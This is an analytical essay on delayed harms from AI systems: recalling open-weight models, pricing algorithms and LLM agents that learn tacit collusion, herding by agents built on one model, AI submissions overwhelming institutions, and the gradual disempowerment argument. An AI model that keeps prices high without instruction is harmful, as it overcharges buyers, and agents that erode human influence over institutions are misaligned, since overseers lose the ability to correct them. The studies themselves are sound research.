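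The firms investigated include Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which owns the coding tool Cursor (Smalley, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026). DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months (IANS, *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI*, 2026). Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One of these models helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day between guests, hosts and the company's assistant.

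The estimate of "years" is a forecast, and the comparison with Huawei probably exaggerates the work for any single firm. Removing network equipment means sending people to thousands of sites, whereas a firm can often redirect requests from one model to another. Restoring the same quality of service is harder. A firm that has trained a model further on its own records has to repeat that training with the replacement, then test everything that relied on the old model's behavior.

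For the whole economy, years is a more plausible estimate, because nobody knows where all the copies are. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had no contracts with Chinese developers and had paid them nothing, so sales figures are a poor guide to how many firms use these models. The chairmen also warn that the models may behave differently from American ones in ways that ordinary tests miss. If somebody discovered such a fault after two years, each firm would have to find its own copies, much as firms searched for Log4j in December 2021.

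The chairmen want the United States to develop its own open-weight models. That might reduce the risk of sabotage by China, but American weights would be just as hard to recall if they contained an accidental flaw. The chairmen also recommend that organisations find out which models they are running, which would help with both problems. A firm could also test a replacement model before it needs one, so that it knows how long the switch would take.

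## Pricing and trading in markets

A firm learns less from testing a pricing agent on its own machines than from testing other models this way, because the agent's profits depend on what rivals charge, and rivals respond to its prices. If a petrol station installs an agent that raises its price, the station across the road may raise its price too, and it can then no longer serve as a control group even though it hasn't installed the agent. Drivers who go elsewhere for cheaper petrol spread the effect to other stations. Customers can't tell how much of the price is due to the agent, since nobody observes what the price would have been without it.

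Firms can keep prices high without an agreement if each expects rivals to respond to a price cut by cutting their own prices. Economists call this tacit collusion. They have generally thought it very hard for people to sustain, which is one reason competition authorities have been lenient about it.

### How algorithms learn to keep prices high

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano et al., 2020) simulates two firms that sell similar products and each let a simple learning program, based on a method called Q-learning, set their prices. In each period, the two programs simultaneously choose from 15 prices. The product costs 1 to make. If each firm considered only the current period, both would charge about 1.47, the competitive price. A monopolist would charge about 1.9. The 15 options range from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly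 price.

Each program sees only the two prices from the previous period, which gives 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations. For every situation s and every price a, it stores an estimate, Q(s, a), of the profit it will earn from then on if it chooses that price. After each period it updates one of these 3,375 estimates:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Here π is the profit just earned, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate for the new situation s′. The discount factor δ, set at 0.95, is the weight on future profit. The learning rate α, 0.15 in the main experiment, is the weight on the newest result.

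High prices can emerge from this rule roughly as follows.

1. At first both programs choose prices at random, and they do so less and less often as time passes.
2. When one program undercuts the other, it sells more and earns more in that period, so its estimate for the cut rises.
3. The other program is now in a situation where its rival is cheap. Its own trials have shown that a lower price does better there, so it cuts as well.
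4. The first program's profits fall. Because each estimate includes the value of the next situation, the estimate for the original cut falls too.
5. Once that estimate drops below the one for staying high, both programs stay high.

In a study by Calvano and colleagues, pricing programs earned 70 to 90 per cent of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have earned. To test whether retaliation sustained the high prices, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program lowered its price from a typical 1.78 to about 1.54 in the next period, and in most cases both returned to the old price after five to seven periods. The cut reduced the first program's long-run profit by 3 to 4 per cent on average. When the programs had no access to past prices, and so could not retaliate, most of the extra profit disappeared.

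The programs never exchanged messages, and their code contained no instruction to collude. Anyone who reviewed the code before release would have found an ordinary instruction to learn which actions were profitable.

Learning took about 850,000 periods with middling settings, which is eight years at one period every five minutes, although prices began to rise much earlier. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, the programs' extra profit fell from 85 to about 20 per cent of the cartel level, but they regained much of the lost profit in less than a tenth of the original learning time. A short advance test against an unfamiliar rival could therefore show fairly competitive prices just before they rose.

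### Petrol stations in Germany

The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software that uses machine learning became widely available in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) had the prices of every station in the country from 2016 to 2018. They had no list of the stations that used the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how often a station changed its price each day, by how much, and how quickly it responded to a rival. For each of these three measures, they found the week with the strongest statistical evidence of a break. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of the three breaks fell within four weeks of each other. About 30 per cent of stations met this test, and most of the breaks came in mid-2017.

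Simply comparing stations that adopted the software with those that didn't could mislead, because an energetic manager might buy it and also raise profits in other ways. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software to predict whether each of its stations would. A head office that subsidises the software makes adoption more likely at all its stations, whoever manages them.

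They then compared margins, the difference between the retail and wholesale price.

| Local market | Change in average margin |
|---|---|
| One station, which adopts | No significant change |
| Two stations, one adopts | None |
| Two stations, both adopt | Up 3.2 cents a litre, or about 38% |

The second row shows how a staged rollout could miss the harm. Trying the software at one of a town's two stations would have been a sensible canary, but on these results the chain would have seen no rise in margins. Margins rose only where the competitor adopted too, and the rise began about a year later. Where both stations had adopted, they also became more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut, but no more likely to follow a price increase. Both the delay and this change in behaviour are consistent with the programs learning.

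The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, describe a later version of the same research, which used four habits to class about 20 per cent of stations as adopters. It found that margins rose by almost 40 per cent where every station in a two- or three-station market adopted. The announcement of a talk by Ershov (MSI, 2024) puts the rise at 30 per cent. The published version by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, again found that margins rose only if all the stations in such a market adopted.

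Nobody outside the companies knows which stations used which program. Harrington (2024) points out that many German stations adopted software from one supplier, a2i Systems. If neighbouring stations shared a supplier, its software may have coordinated their prices directly, which would make the study weaker evidence that separate programs learn to collude.

This evidence also took about three years to appear, in a country where every station must report each price change to a public authority. In most markets, researchers have no such record.

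### Pricing agents built on language models

Language models are already trained when a firm starts using them, so they avoid the slow learning that was a good reason to doubt that Q-learning would cause much trouble in practice. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, gave two of them the same kind of pricing task. They instructed each agent in everyday language to maximise long-term profit, without mentioning collusion, retaliation or price wars. The agents saw each other's prices but could not communicate, and nobody told them that their competitor was a computer. The agents quickly settled on prices well above the competitive level. A revision from August 2026 reports that the result also holds for GPT-5.2, a newer OpenAI model.

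Small differences in the instructions mattered a good deal. One version repeated that the agent should focus on long-term profit, and another mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. Both led to high prices, but the first brought profits close to a monopolist's. Under that version, the agents also wrote more about avoiding price wars in their reasoning. To test whether this reasoning affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset some sessions to an earlier point and replaced the agent's reasoning with a passage in favour of avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices. An approver who read either set of instructions would have seen a normal business goal.

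*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that a recent closed-source model raised prices by 57 per cent when two patient copies competed, compared with 22 per cent for the open model DeepSeek-R1. Differences in model size did little to prevent high prices. A simple instruction to avoid collusion, without saying how, brought the price close to cost. However, this helps only if firms include the instruction, and they profit from leaving it out.

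How a firm connects the model to the market can also reverse the result. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied two sellers of identical goods, where the cheaper seller takes the whole market. Agents that set one price every period, after reading the full record of past prices, could keep prices high. Agents that assigned probabilities to a range of prices every 25 periods, based on a summary of their own profits, moved towards competitive prices when they played each other. In some markets with one agent of each kind, one agent set a high price and the other regularly undercut it, but both still charged more than cost. An auditor would therefore need to know what data the agent receives and how often it sets prices, as well as its model and instructions.

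If language-model agents reach high prices without a long learning period, the harm could start soon after firms adopt them, rather than a year later as in Germany. Investigators might not find evidence sooner, because they would still have to work out what the competitive price would have been.

### Many agents built on one model

Agents can also cause harm by making the same mistake at the same time. Suppose a hundred investment funds each use an agent, and a large bank fails. If the agents are independent and each has a 10 per cent chance of misreading the news and selling everything, about ten funds sell and the market can probably absorb the sales. If all hundred run on one model that has a 10 per cent chance of misreading the news, there is a 90 per cent chance that nobody sells and a 10 per cent chance that everybody does. The expected number of sellers is ten in both cases, and any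 single fund's record would look the same, so the difference would stay hidden until a bank failed. The shared misreading is a latent defect, and testing one agent at a time cannot show how many others have it.

The Financial Stability Board, which brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators from major economies, warned in November 2024 that widespread use of the same AI models and data could make trading more correlated and worsen market stress. Something similar happened without language models in August 2007. Many hedge funds that picked shares by computer had independently built up much the same positions, and when at least one large fund apparently sold its holdings quickly, the others suffered heavy losses within days.

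Agents that use the same model do not necessarily behave alike. The agents that Bichler and colleagues tested behaved very differently depending on what they read and how often they acted, and real funds also differ in their data, limits and customers. These differences probably help keep agents from all acting the same way, but they may matter less when the same alarming headline reaches every agent at once.

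### Why trading halts miss gradual changes

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) distinguishes sudden risks from those that slowly erode something of value across society. Its scenario of an electricity market run by AI agents includes both herding, which makes prices volatile, and tacit collusion.

Stock exchanges use circuit breakers, which halt trading after a sharp fall. In the United States, a fall of 7 per cent in the S&P 500 share index from the previous day's close stops trading for 15 minutes, a fall of 13 per cent stops it again, and a fall of 20 per cent closes the market for the day. A halt gives people time to check whether the news is real and to switch off a faulty agent. It can help in a panic among agents built on the same model, provided that their trades move the whole index. In August 2007 the funds' losses came from particular combinations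 of shares, and the overall market moved too little to trigger a halt.

A gradual fall does not trigger a circuit breaker, because the breaker measures each day's fall from a new starting price. If agents push an index down by 0.1 per cent a day for 250 trading days, it loses 22 per cent without a halt in trading. A fall of that size in one day would close the market. Similarly, where both petrol stations in a German local market adopted the software, average prices rose by 4 cents a litre. Even if the whole rise had come within a month, it would have averaged about 0.13 cents a day, and stations often change their prices several times a day.

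A yearly limit on total price change would catch a slow drift, but it would also catch every legitimate response to a rise in the cost of oil. Halting petrol sales would also hurt drivers more than paying an extra four cents a litre does.

### Doubts, and benefits for buyers

Researchers do not yet know how far the laboratory results apply to real markets. In the simulations by Calvano and colleagues, the extra profit fell to 64 per cent of the cartel level with three firms and 56 per cent with four, and to less than 60 per cent when a competitor entered and left at random. They caution that they tested one kind of algorithm in a simple market, and that coordination may be harder between different kinds. Bichler and colleagues ran every pairing of seven other learning algorithms and found that most reached competitive prices. Of the 21 pairings that excluded one particular algorithm, 20 did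 so within ten million periods. Whether prices stay competitive therefore depends a lot on which algorithms firms use, and firms rarely disclose this.

Pricing agents can also lower prices. Some of the language-model agents in the same experiments profited by undercutting slower rivals. In Germany, stations with no local competitor lowered their highest prices after adopting the software.

Buyers may gain from having their own agents, because an agent can compare every shop quickly and cheaply. For example, suppose two petrol stations each sell 1,000 litres a day at a margin of 10 cents a litre, earning €100. If one cuts its price by a cent and 5 per cent of the other's customers notice and switch, it sells 1,050 litres at a margin of 9 cents and earns €94.50, so the cut lowers its profit. If agents do the searching and half of the other's customers switch, it earns €135.

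But if the rival matches the cut within minutes, hardly anyone has time to switch, and both stations earn €90. The reward for cutting prices disappears, however well buyers search. German stations have to publish their prices so that motorists can find the cheapest fuel, but the same data let pricing software track every competitor. Calvano and colleagues found that even when the two products were perfect substitutes and every buyer chose the cheaper one, the programs kept more than 77 per cent of the cartel's extra profit. Easier search probably helps buyers most where some sellers respond slowly or new ones can enter easily.

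### What the law can detect

Competition law mostly prohibits agreements between rivals. According to Clark and Ershov, a firm that adopts pricing software on its own does not break the law in most jurisdictions, even if prices rise as a result. US cases have therefore focused on software that competitors share, where investigators can look for contracts and data exchanges.

The best-known cases concern RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. Tenants and others brought more than 20 lawsuits in 2022 and 2023, alleging that the software let landlords coordinate on higher rents. Davis Polk's *New laws regulating algorithmic pricing enacted in New York and California* notes that courts disagree about the legal test, and that evidence on whether the software used competitors' information has been important to the outcomes. RealPage has settled with the federal government, but a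 group of states is pursuing its own claims, as Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports. A judge cancelled the March 2027 jury trial date in the District of Columbia's case, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

Consumer Reports' *How U.S. States are Tackling Algorithmic Pricing* counted seven state bills on algorithmic price fixing in 2024 and 33 by July 2025, 26 of them on rents. California's law, AB 325, covers all industries and took effect on 1 January 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire* explains that it applies to "common pricing algorithms", meaning technology that two or more parties use and that relies on competitors' data to influence a price. Arnold & Porter (2025) note that the law prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. It also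 prohibits coercing anyone to adopt a recommended price, but does not define coercion.

| Law | What an investigator must find | Separate agents that learn to keep prices high |
|---|---|---|
| General competition law | An agreement between rivals | Usually missed |
| California's AB 325 | Shared software that uses competitors' data, plus an agreement or coercion | Missed unless there is also an agreement or coercion |
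| New York's rent law | Landlords who use the banned kind of software to set rents | Missed outside housing |

Two shops that use the same language model to set prices from each other's public prices might fit California's definition, but a plaintiff would still have to prove an agreement or coercion. New York's law does not require measuring harm, so it can apply before anyone knows whether rents have risen. But a federal judge found RealPage "marginally" likely to succeed in arguing that the law restricts free speech (Law360, *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law*). The judge blocked part of the law for now, and RealPage is opposing the state's request for reconsideration (Law360, *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*). Terziev and Gulker (2026), in *Rent-setting algorithms require targeted regulation, not new laws*, object that fragmented and vague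 state laws leave software companies and their customers unsure what is legal.

An authority could also test the software itself. Calvano and colleagues, like Clark and Ershov, suggest running pricing algorithms in simulated markets to see whether they punish price cuts. An investigator can repeat such a test thousands of times, which is impossible with human managers, and doesn't need to find messages between the firms. But programs learn to coordinate with particular partners, so a convincing test would also need the rivals' agents, set up as they are in the real market. A firm can't obtain those before it launches its own agent. A court or competition authority could demand them, though probably only after somebody became suspicious of the prices.

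## Changes to laws, standards and public institutions

Courts and competition authorities can deal with a harmful pricing agent only if people bring them honest claims, obey their rulings and keep the skills to do the work. These bodies are institutions, or sets of rules and roles that people rely on, as are scientific journals, technical standards and the groups of volunteers who maintain open-source programs. *How AI Destroys Institutions* (Hartzog and Silbey, 2025) argues that the real power of institutions is their ability to adapt without losing legitimacy.

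An agent can alter an institution by drafting its rules, by sending it more comments, claims or papers than its staff can read, or by taking over work that kept people skilled and accountable. In 2023, for example, the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance about stolen water meters that the chatbot ChatGPT had written. Ramiro Rosário, the councillor who proposed the ordinance, revealed this only after it took effect.

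### Why a bad rule stays

Suppose a housing ministry has an agent redraft the rules for rent support, and the agent defines a household as everyone who lives at one address. Parliament approves the new wording, which is shorter than the old, and councils adopt it in January. By summer some adult children have moved out so that their parents keep the payment. Over the next two years councils buy software that applies the definition, and two other ministries copy it into their own rules. In the third year researchers notice that fewer families are taking in elderly relatives, because a grandparent's pension now counts against the family's claim.

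Parliament can repeal the definition in an afternoon, but the councils then have to replace their software, the other ministries have to rewrite their rules, and the families who rearranged their lives have to rearrange them again. In its first year, a trial in three councils would have shown that the payments went out correctly, and probably little else.

The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee its effects. By the time they know the effects, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is a British royal commission of the early 1900s, which thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. Collingridge advised choosing options that are easy to correct later, because he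 thought better forecasting would not be enough.

The economist W. Brian Arthur showed in 1989 how a poor option can win and then stay. In his model, people arrive one at a time and choose between two technologies, A and B. Some prefer A and some prefer B, but each technology also becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Say that a person gets a value of 10 from the one they prefer and 6 from the other, plus 0.1 for every earlier user of the one they choose. Someone who prefers A will then choose B once B's lead exceeds

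(10 − 6) / 0.1 = 40 users

From then on everybody chooses B, and its lead can only grow. Which technology wins may depend on who happened to arrive first.

Arthur's model has no latent defect, but suppose we add one: people discover a fault in B that lowers its value by 20 for every user. If B leads by 100 users, its lead is worth only 10, so all newcomers choose A. If it leads by 300, its lead is worth 30, so all newcomers still choose B, even though everyone would be better off if they could switch to A together at no cost. Whether the fault gets corrected therefore depends on how long it takes to discover. An agent that drafts the same clause for 300 councils in a week could create that lead before anyone has applied the clause.

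One real case is the internet address standard IPv4, published in 1981, which allows about 4.3 billion addresses. Vint Cerf, who settled on that size in the 1970s, has said he thought it was enough for an experiment. By the early 1990s engineers knew the addresses would run out, and in 1995 they published a successor, IPv6, with vastly more. The central pool of unused IPv4 addresses ran out in February 2011. In 2025 roughly half of Google's users still connected over IPv4.

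IPv4 and IPv6 don't work together directly. A network that adopts IPv6 must keep IPv4 to reach everyone who hasn't switched, so it pays for both and gains little by going first. Engineers also found ways for many devices to share one address, which made it easier to stay with IPv4. Economists still argue about whether the standard typewriter keyboard, the usual example of lock-in, is really worse than its rivals, but nobody disputes that IPv4 has too few addresses. The internet still grew enormously, so a locked-in fault can impose lasting costs without being disastrous.

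### Submissions in bulk

An agent can also change how an institution works without changing its rules, by sending more submissions than its staff have time to read. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission asked for public comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the requirement that internet providers treat all traffic alike. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake, and that one college student had filed over 7 million of them with automated software. Many people suspected fraud at the time, but the attorney general didn't publish the count until 2021, more than three years after the commission voted for repeal. Many of the fake comments repeated the same wording, which made them easier to spot, but a language model can word each one differently.

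Open-source projects have the best figures on what has happened since. Outsiders propose changes to a project's code through pull requests, which a maintainer reviews before accepting. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* points out that anyone can now generate a pull request in seconds, while reviewing one takes as long as before.

Apache DataFusion, a program for querying data, had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026) reports that the number of accounts opening their first pull request each month more than tripled between June and October. One account opened twelve in under three hours. On some days the project's automatic tests took more than seven hours to start. The maintainers now limit most contributors to three open pull requests at a time, ask agents not to submit without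 meaningful human oversight, and run the tests on the contributors' own computing allowance. The last change cut the wait to minutes, but the number of open pull requests is still rising.

The maintainers of curl had a similar problem with the security reports they paid rewards for. According to Stenberg's *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, more than 15 per cent of reports used to describe real vulnerabilities, but fewer than 5 per cent did from 2025. Three or four people worked on each report, often for half an hour or more. At three people and half an hour each, the team's time spent on reports for every real vulnerability rose from about ten hours to about thirty. The team stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026. Comparable programmes, including those for Ruby and Rails, had seen no meaningful increase in reports, so curl's experience is a poor guide to other projects.

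GitHub also changed its own rules. From 17 June 2026 it let maintainers cap each outsider's open pull requests, and from 29 June it let them stop outsiders from filing problem reports (Chiang 2026, *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*). By 20 November a site that tracks large projects listed 221 with policies on AI contributions, and 24 of those policies banned them. *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus 2026) describes several projects that have gone further by refusing all outside pull requests and having their own agents write the changes.

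It is less clear whether the number of low-quality AI pull requests is still rising. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) found that the number flagged by maintainers rose from mid-2025 to a peak in May 2026, but DataFusion's worst months came after that. The number flagged may have fallen since May because maintainers have become too busy to flag anything, or because the code has improved. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) estimates that about 80 per cent of the pull requests to one terminal program now involve AI, and finds that over the past year they have gone from plain wrong to roughly right.

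Science has had the same problem. *Ban for Authors Submitting AI Content 'Welcome but Unenforceable'* cites an estimate of nearly 150,000 invented references in papers posted in 2025 on four preprint servers, which publish papers before peer review. arXiv, the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science, began requiring first-time authors to get an endorsement from an established author (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East). In May 2026 it announced a one-year ban for authors who submit a language model's output without checking it (404 Media). The ban requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as a citation of a paper that does not exist (CERN Courier, 2026). This standard of proof is sensible, but it catches only careless authors and will miss those who check the references and nothing else.

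### Losses that take years to show

Maintainers noticed all this within weeks because a backlog is easy to count. Damage to skill or trust is much harder to see, and the measures that reduce a backlog may cause some of that damage.

Lamb used to give newcomers priority because the projects needed programmers and teaching newcomers was an investment in the community. In *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (2026), Lamb plans to concentrate on people who use the software. This is a reasonable way to spend scarce time, and Lamb thinks beginners can learn more from AI tools than from an overworked maintainer. But today's newcomers are the people most likely to maintain the project in ten years, and if fewer of them stay, nobody will notice until the current maintainers retire. The number of open pull requests is therefore a poor measure of a project's health, since a project can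 lower it immediately by rejecting all contributions.

Review can also become a formality. Lamb finds it increasingly common for maintainers to approve a change seemingly just because a coding agent approved it. In one part of DataFusion, different authors sent a series of small patches that each looked like a repair. Each patch handled a new kind of query but also introduced bugs that gave wrong answers. The maintainers eventually stopped accepting the patches and began a redesign, which required somebody who understood the whole system.

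Medicine offers one of the few measurements of skill before and after people began to rely on AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one growth fell from 28.4 per cent before its introduction to 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the fall. Still, it suggests that people can lose skill within months. The fall could be detected only because the centres had earlier records and still did some examinations without AI, whereas a ministry whose agent drafts every bill has no record of its staff's earlier skill and no current work done without the agent.

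Trust is even harder to measure. Hartzog and Silbey argue that AI undermines courts, universities and the press even when it works as intended, so the harm can occur without any misuse to detect (Stanford CIS's *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*). But a review in Jotwell notes that polls have shown public trust in institutions falling year after year. A further fall after 2026 would be consistent with both their argument and a continuation of that trend.

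### The gradual disempowerment argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) takes the worry about lost skill and influence to its extreme. It argues that humans could permanently lose control of the economy, culture and government without any AI seizing power.

1. Large social systems such as markets and states serve human interests fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
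2. People keep these systems in line partly by explicit means, such as voting and choosing what to buy. They also do it implicitly, because the systems need human workers, soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate.
3. As AI replaces human labour and judgement, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
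5. The systems affect one another. A company that gains economic power can use it to change the law, for example, and the new law can then increase its economic power.
6. If several systems drift in this way together, people may end up unable to influence them at all, and the loss may be impossible to reverse.

A government that wants to do something cruel currently needs thousands of people to carry it out, and some will object, leak or work slowly. No constitution mentions this protection. A finance ministry that has an agent process its tax cases saves money and probably makes fewer mistakes, but it also loses some of the people who might have refused an unlawful order. An official who considered only that change would have good reason to approve it, and equally good reason to approve the next, so a series of reasonable decisions could remove the protection.

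The fourth and fifth steps are plausible, though Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate how strong these effects would be. The whole argument also depends on AI becoming a cheaper and better substitute for people in nearly every role. Many readers thought that was a remote prospect in January 2025, but it seems much less remote now.

### Replies

Institutions do adapt. GitHub, curl and arXiv, for example, all changed their rules within months. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes things worse, and leave out the strikes, protests and political movements that would push back. Past technologies have met plenty of resistance. But Jedlička also lists lock-in among the social forces that would shape the outcome, and people tend to organise against harms they can see. The open-source projects reacted to an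 overflowing queue, but there has been no similar reaction to the possible loss of future maintainers.

In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen expects competition to protect people. He sees no reason why AI systems in China and America would collude against humans, and thinks that many owners with many systems will keep one another in check. This is a strong argument against the risk of collusion, but the risk Kulveit and colleagues describe doesn't depend on collusion. They argue that competition causes the problem, because a firm or state that keeps slower human decision-makers loses ground to one that doesn't. Checks between rivals help citizens only while the rivals need something from those citizens.

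*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes a more detailed case against the argument. It says people will still own the capital that AI makes productive, so they will still have income and decide what gets produced. If AI systems serve their owners faithfully, the heads of governments and AI companies can ask them for honest warnings and then coordinate. The paper sees the realistic danger as a few people ending up with nearly all the power, and considers the loss of control by everyone perhaps a tenth as likely. That may well be right, but in either case most people's votes and labour would have stopped mattering.

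In an interview with Rob Wiblin, David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, answers the point about ownership with a historical example. The English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet most of the new wealth went to others. Duvenaud admits that people might keep their property rights and calls this one of the "fuzzier parts" of the story.

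*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also suggests leaving most of the work until later, because people will have time to understand a gradual problem and AI to help them solve it. This works if the evidence comes while it is still easy to stop using the agent and somebody still knows how to do the job without it. With the housing rule, the evidence was lost and repeal became difficult too soon. It seems wiser to put off the larger question but keep particular delegations easy to undo, for instance by putting an expiry date on the agent's authority.

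The argument is also hard to test. Duvenaud expects services to become cheaper and better at first, perhaps for a long time, so a decade of such improvement would not count against it. Some parts are easier to check. If governments treat citizens well because they need them, then governments that live on oil income should be less accountable than those that live on taxes. Many political scientists have found this pattern, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. That suggests institutions that are already strong can survive when a government depends less on its citizens' taxes.

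### Early signs and divided responsibility

An observer who wanted evidence of institutional damage before it became permanent could look for several things, each of which has an innocent explanation.

| Sign | When it might appear | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Queues grow and replies take longer | Weeks | More people are taking part |
| Officials stop changing an agent's drafts | Months | The drafts have improved |
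| Staff do the work worse without the agent than they once did | Months to years | The cases have become harder |
| Nobody can explain a rule without asking the agent | Years | The rule was always obscure |
| Fewer beginners become experts | Years | Other jobs pay better |

The third sign is probably the most useful, because it measures the ability to go back. The second is weak by itself. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how real conversations with AI can disempower people, notes that deferring to an AI is not in itself a sign of disempowerment, since an official who accepts good advice has lost nothing. Duvenaud mentions a planned index to track how much influence people are losing, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal definition of gradual disempowerment so that long-term tracking might reveal it early. Without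 such a definition, two observers of the same ministry could disagree about whether anything was wrong.

Even clear damage would be hard to trace to one action. Suppose a project's maintainers can review 40 pull requests a week, and 60 agents each send one every week. The backlog grows by 20 a week and reaches about 1,000 after a year, and the most experienced maintainer quits. If any one agent had sent nothing, the backlog would still have grown by 19 a week, and the maintainer would almost certainly have quit anyway. Each operator can therefore truthfully deny that their agent made the difference. Most operators may have meant well, as Lamb believes of the people behind the flood of pull requests to DataFusion.

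Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that investigators should ask how several causes worked together over time to produce a harm, instead of looking for the one system that caused it. This approach suits the backlog and should help people design better limits, but it doesn't settle whom a court should hold responsible.

With the housing rule, the agent's act is easy to identify because one agent wrote one sentence. But an official then checked that sentence, parliament passed it, councils built software around it, and two ministries copied it without asking how it had worked. Much of the eventual harm came from these later decisions, which would not appear in the agent's log.

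## Getting evidence sooner

In the housing example, researchers noticed only in the third year that fewer families were taking in elderly relatives. A council might have noticed sooner by tracking an early sign, such as how many families asked how a grandparent's pension would affect their claim. The ministry could also have kept some councils on the old rule for comparison, searched other offices' existing records, or simulated the new rule before adopting it.

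### Early measures that predict late outcomes

A surrogate measure is an early measurement used to predict a later outcome. For example, cancer researchers use tumour size to predict survival. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several early measures into one prediction.

Their method needs two sets of records. One comes from an experiment that is too recent to show the long-term outcome. The other covers different people and contains both their early measures and their long-term outcome. From this older set the analyst works out the surrogate index:

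μ(s, x) = average long-term outcome of people with early measures s and background x

If the experiment assigned people at random, the analyst then calculates:

estimated long-term effect = average μ with the change − average μ without it

Suppose an agent rewrites the letters a council sends to tenants who owe rent. The council wants to know how the new letters will affect evictions over three years. In old records, each payment missed in the first three months raises the predicted chance of eviction by 4 percentage points, and each unanswered letter raises it by 1 point. The new letters reduce missed payments by 0.5 per household but increase unanswered letters by 0.4. The estimated effect is −0.5 × 4 + 0.4 × 1 = −1.6 percentage points, so the council expects fewer evictions.

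This estimate is right only under three conditions. First, the tenants who got the new letters must be comparable with those who didn't, which random assignment ensures. Second, the letters must affect evictions only through the early measures, so that two tenants with the same early measures face the same risk whichever letter they got. Third, the link between early measures and evictions must be the same in both sets of records. If the new letters frighten some tenants into paying with expensive loans, the second condition fails, because missed payments fall now but evictions rise later.

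Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in Riverside, California, which had a randomised trial and nine years of follow-up. They set aside Riverside's long-term results and built the index using records from three other places.

| Method | Estimated effect on average employment over nine years |
|---|---|
| Use all nine years of results | +6.4 points |
| Assume the average effect in the first six quarters lasts | +11.7 points |
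| Surrogate index from six quarters | +6.1 points |
| Surrogate index from one quarter | +1.1 points |

Six quarters of data gave almost the right answer, but the researchers already knew that answer when they judged six quarters to be enough. An official in the programme's first year would not have known it. The estimate from one quarter of data was wrong by more than five points, even though its standard error, the usual measure of statistical uncertainty, was only 0.3 points. Without the assumption that early measures capture the programme's whole effect, the six-quarter data are consistent with any effect from a fall of 18.6 points to a rise of 12.4 points.

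Athey and colleagues suggest building a library of indices that have matched long-term results. Such a library would help with actions people repeat often, such as job training, but much less with an action nobody has tried.

### When the early measure improves and patients die

The second condition failed badly in heart medicine. Heart attack survivors who have extra, early heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppress those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saved lives. Its researchers first gave patients a drug. The extra beats subsided in 1,727 of them, and the researchers then randomly assigned these patients to a drug or a placebo.

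The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) covers an average of ten months, during which 56 of the 730 patients on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. That is about one extra death for every 22 patients treated. The drugs were meant to prevent non-fatal cardiac arrests and deaths from irregular heartbeat, but there were 33 of these on the drugs and 9 on placebo. The researchers stopped this part of the trial. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reports a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

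Every patient in the comparison had already responded well by the surrogate measure. The extra beats predicted death in untreated patients, but the drugs evidently harmed the heart in some way the beats did not reflect. Measuring the beats in more patients would only have made doctors more confident in the wrong prediction.

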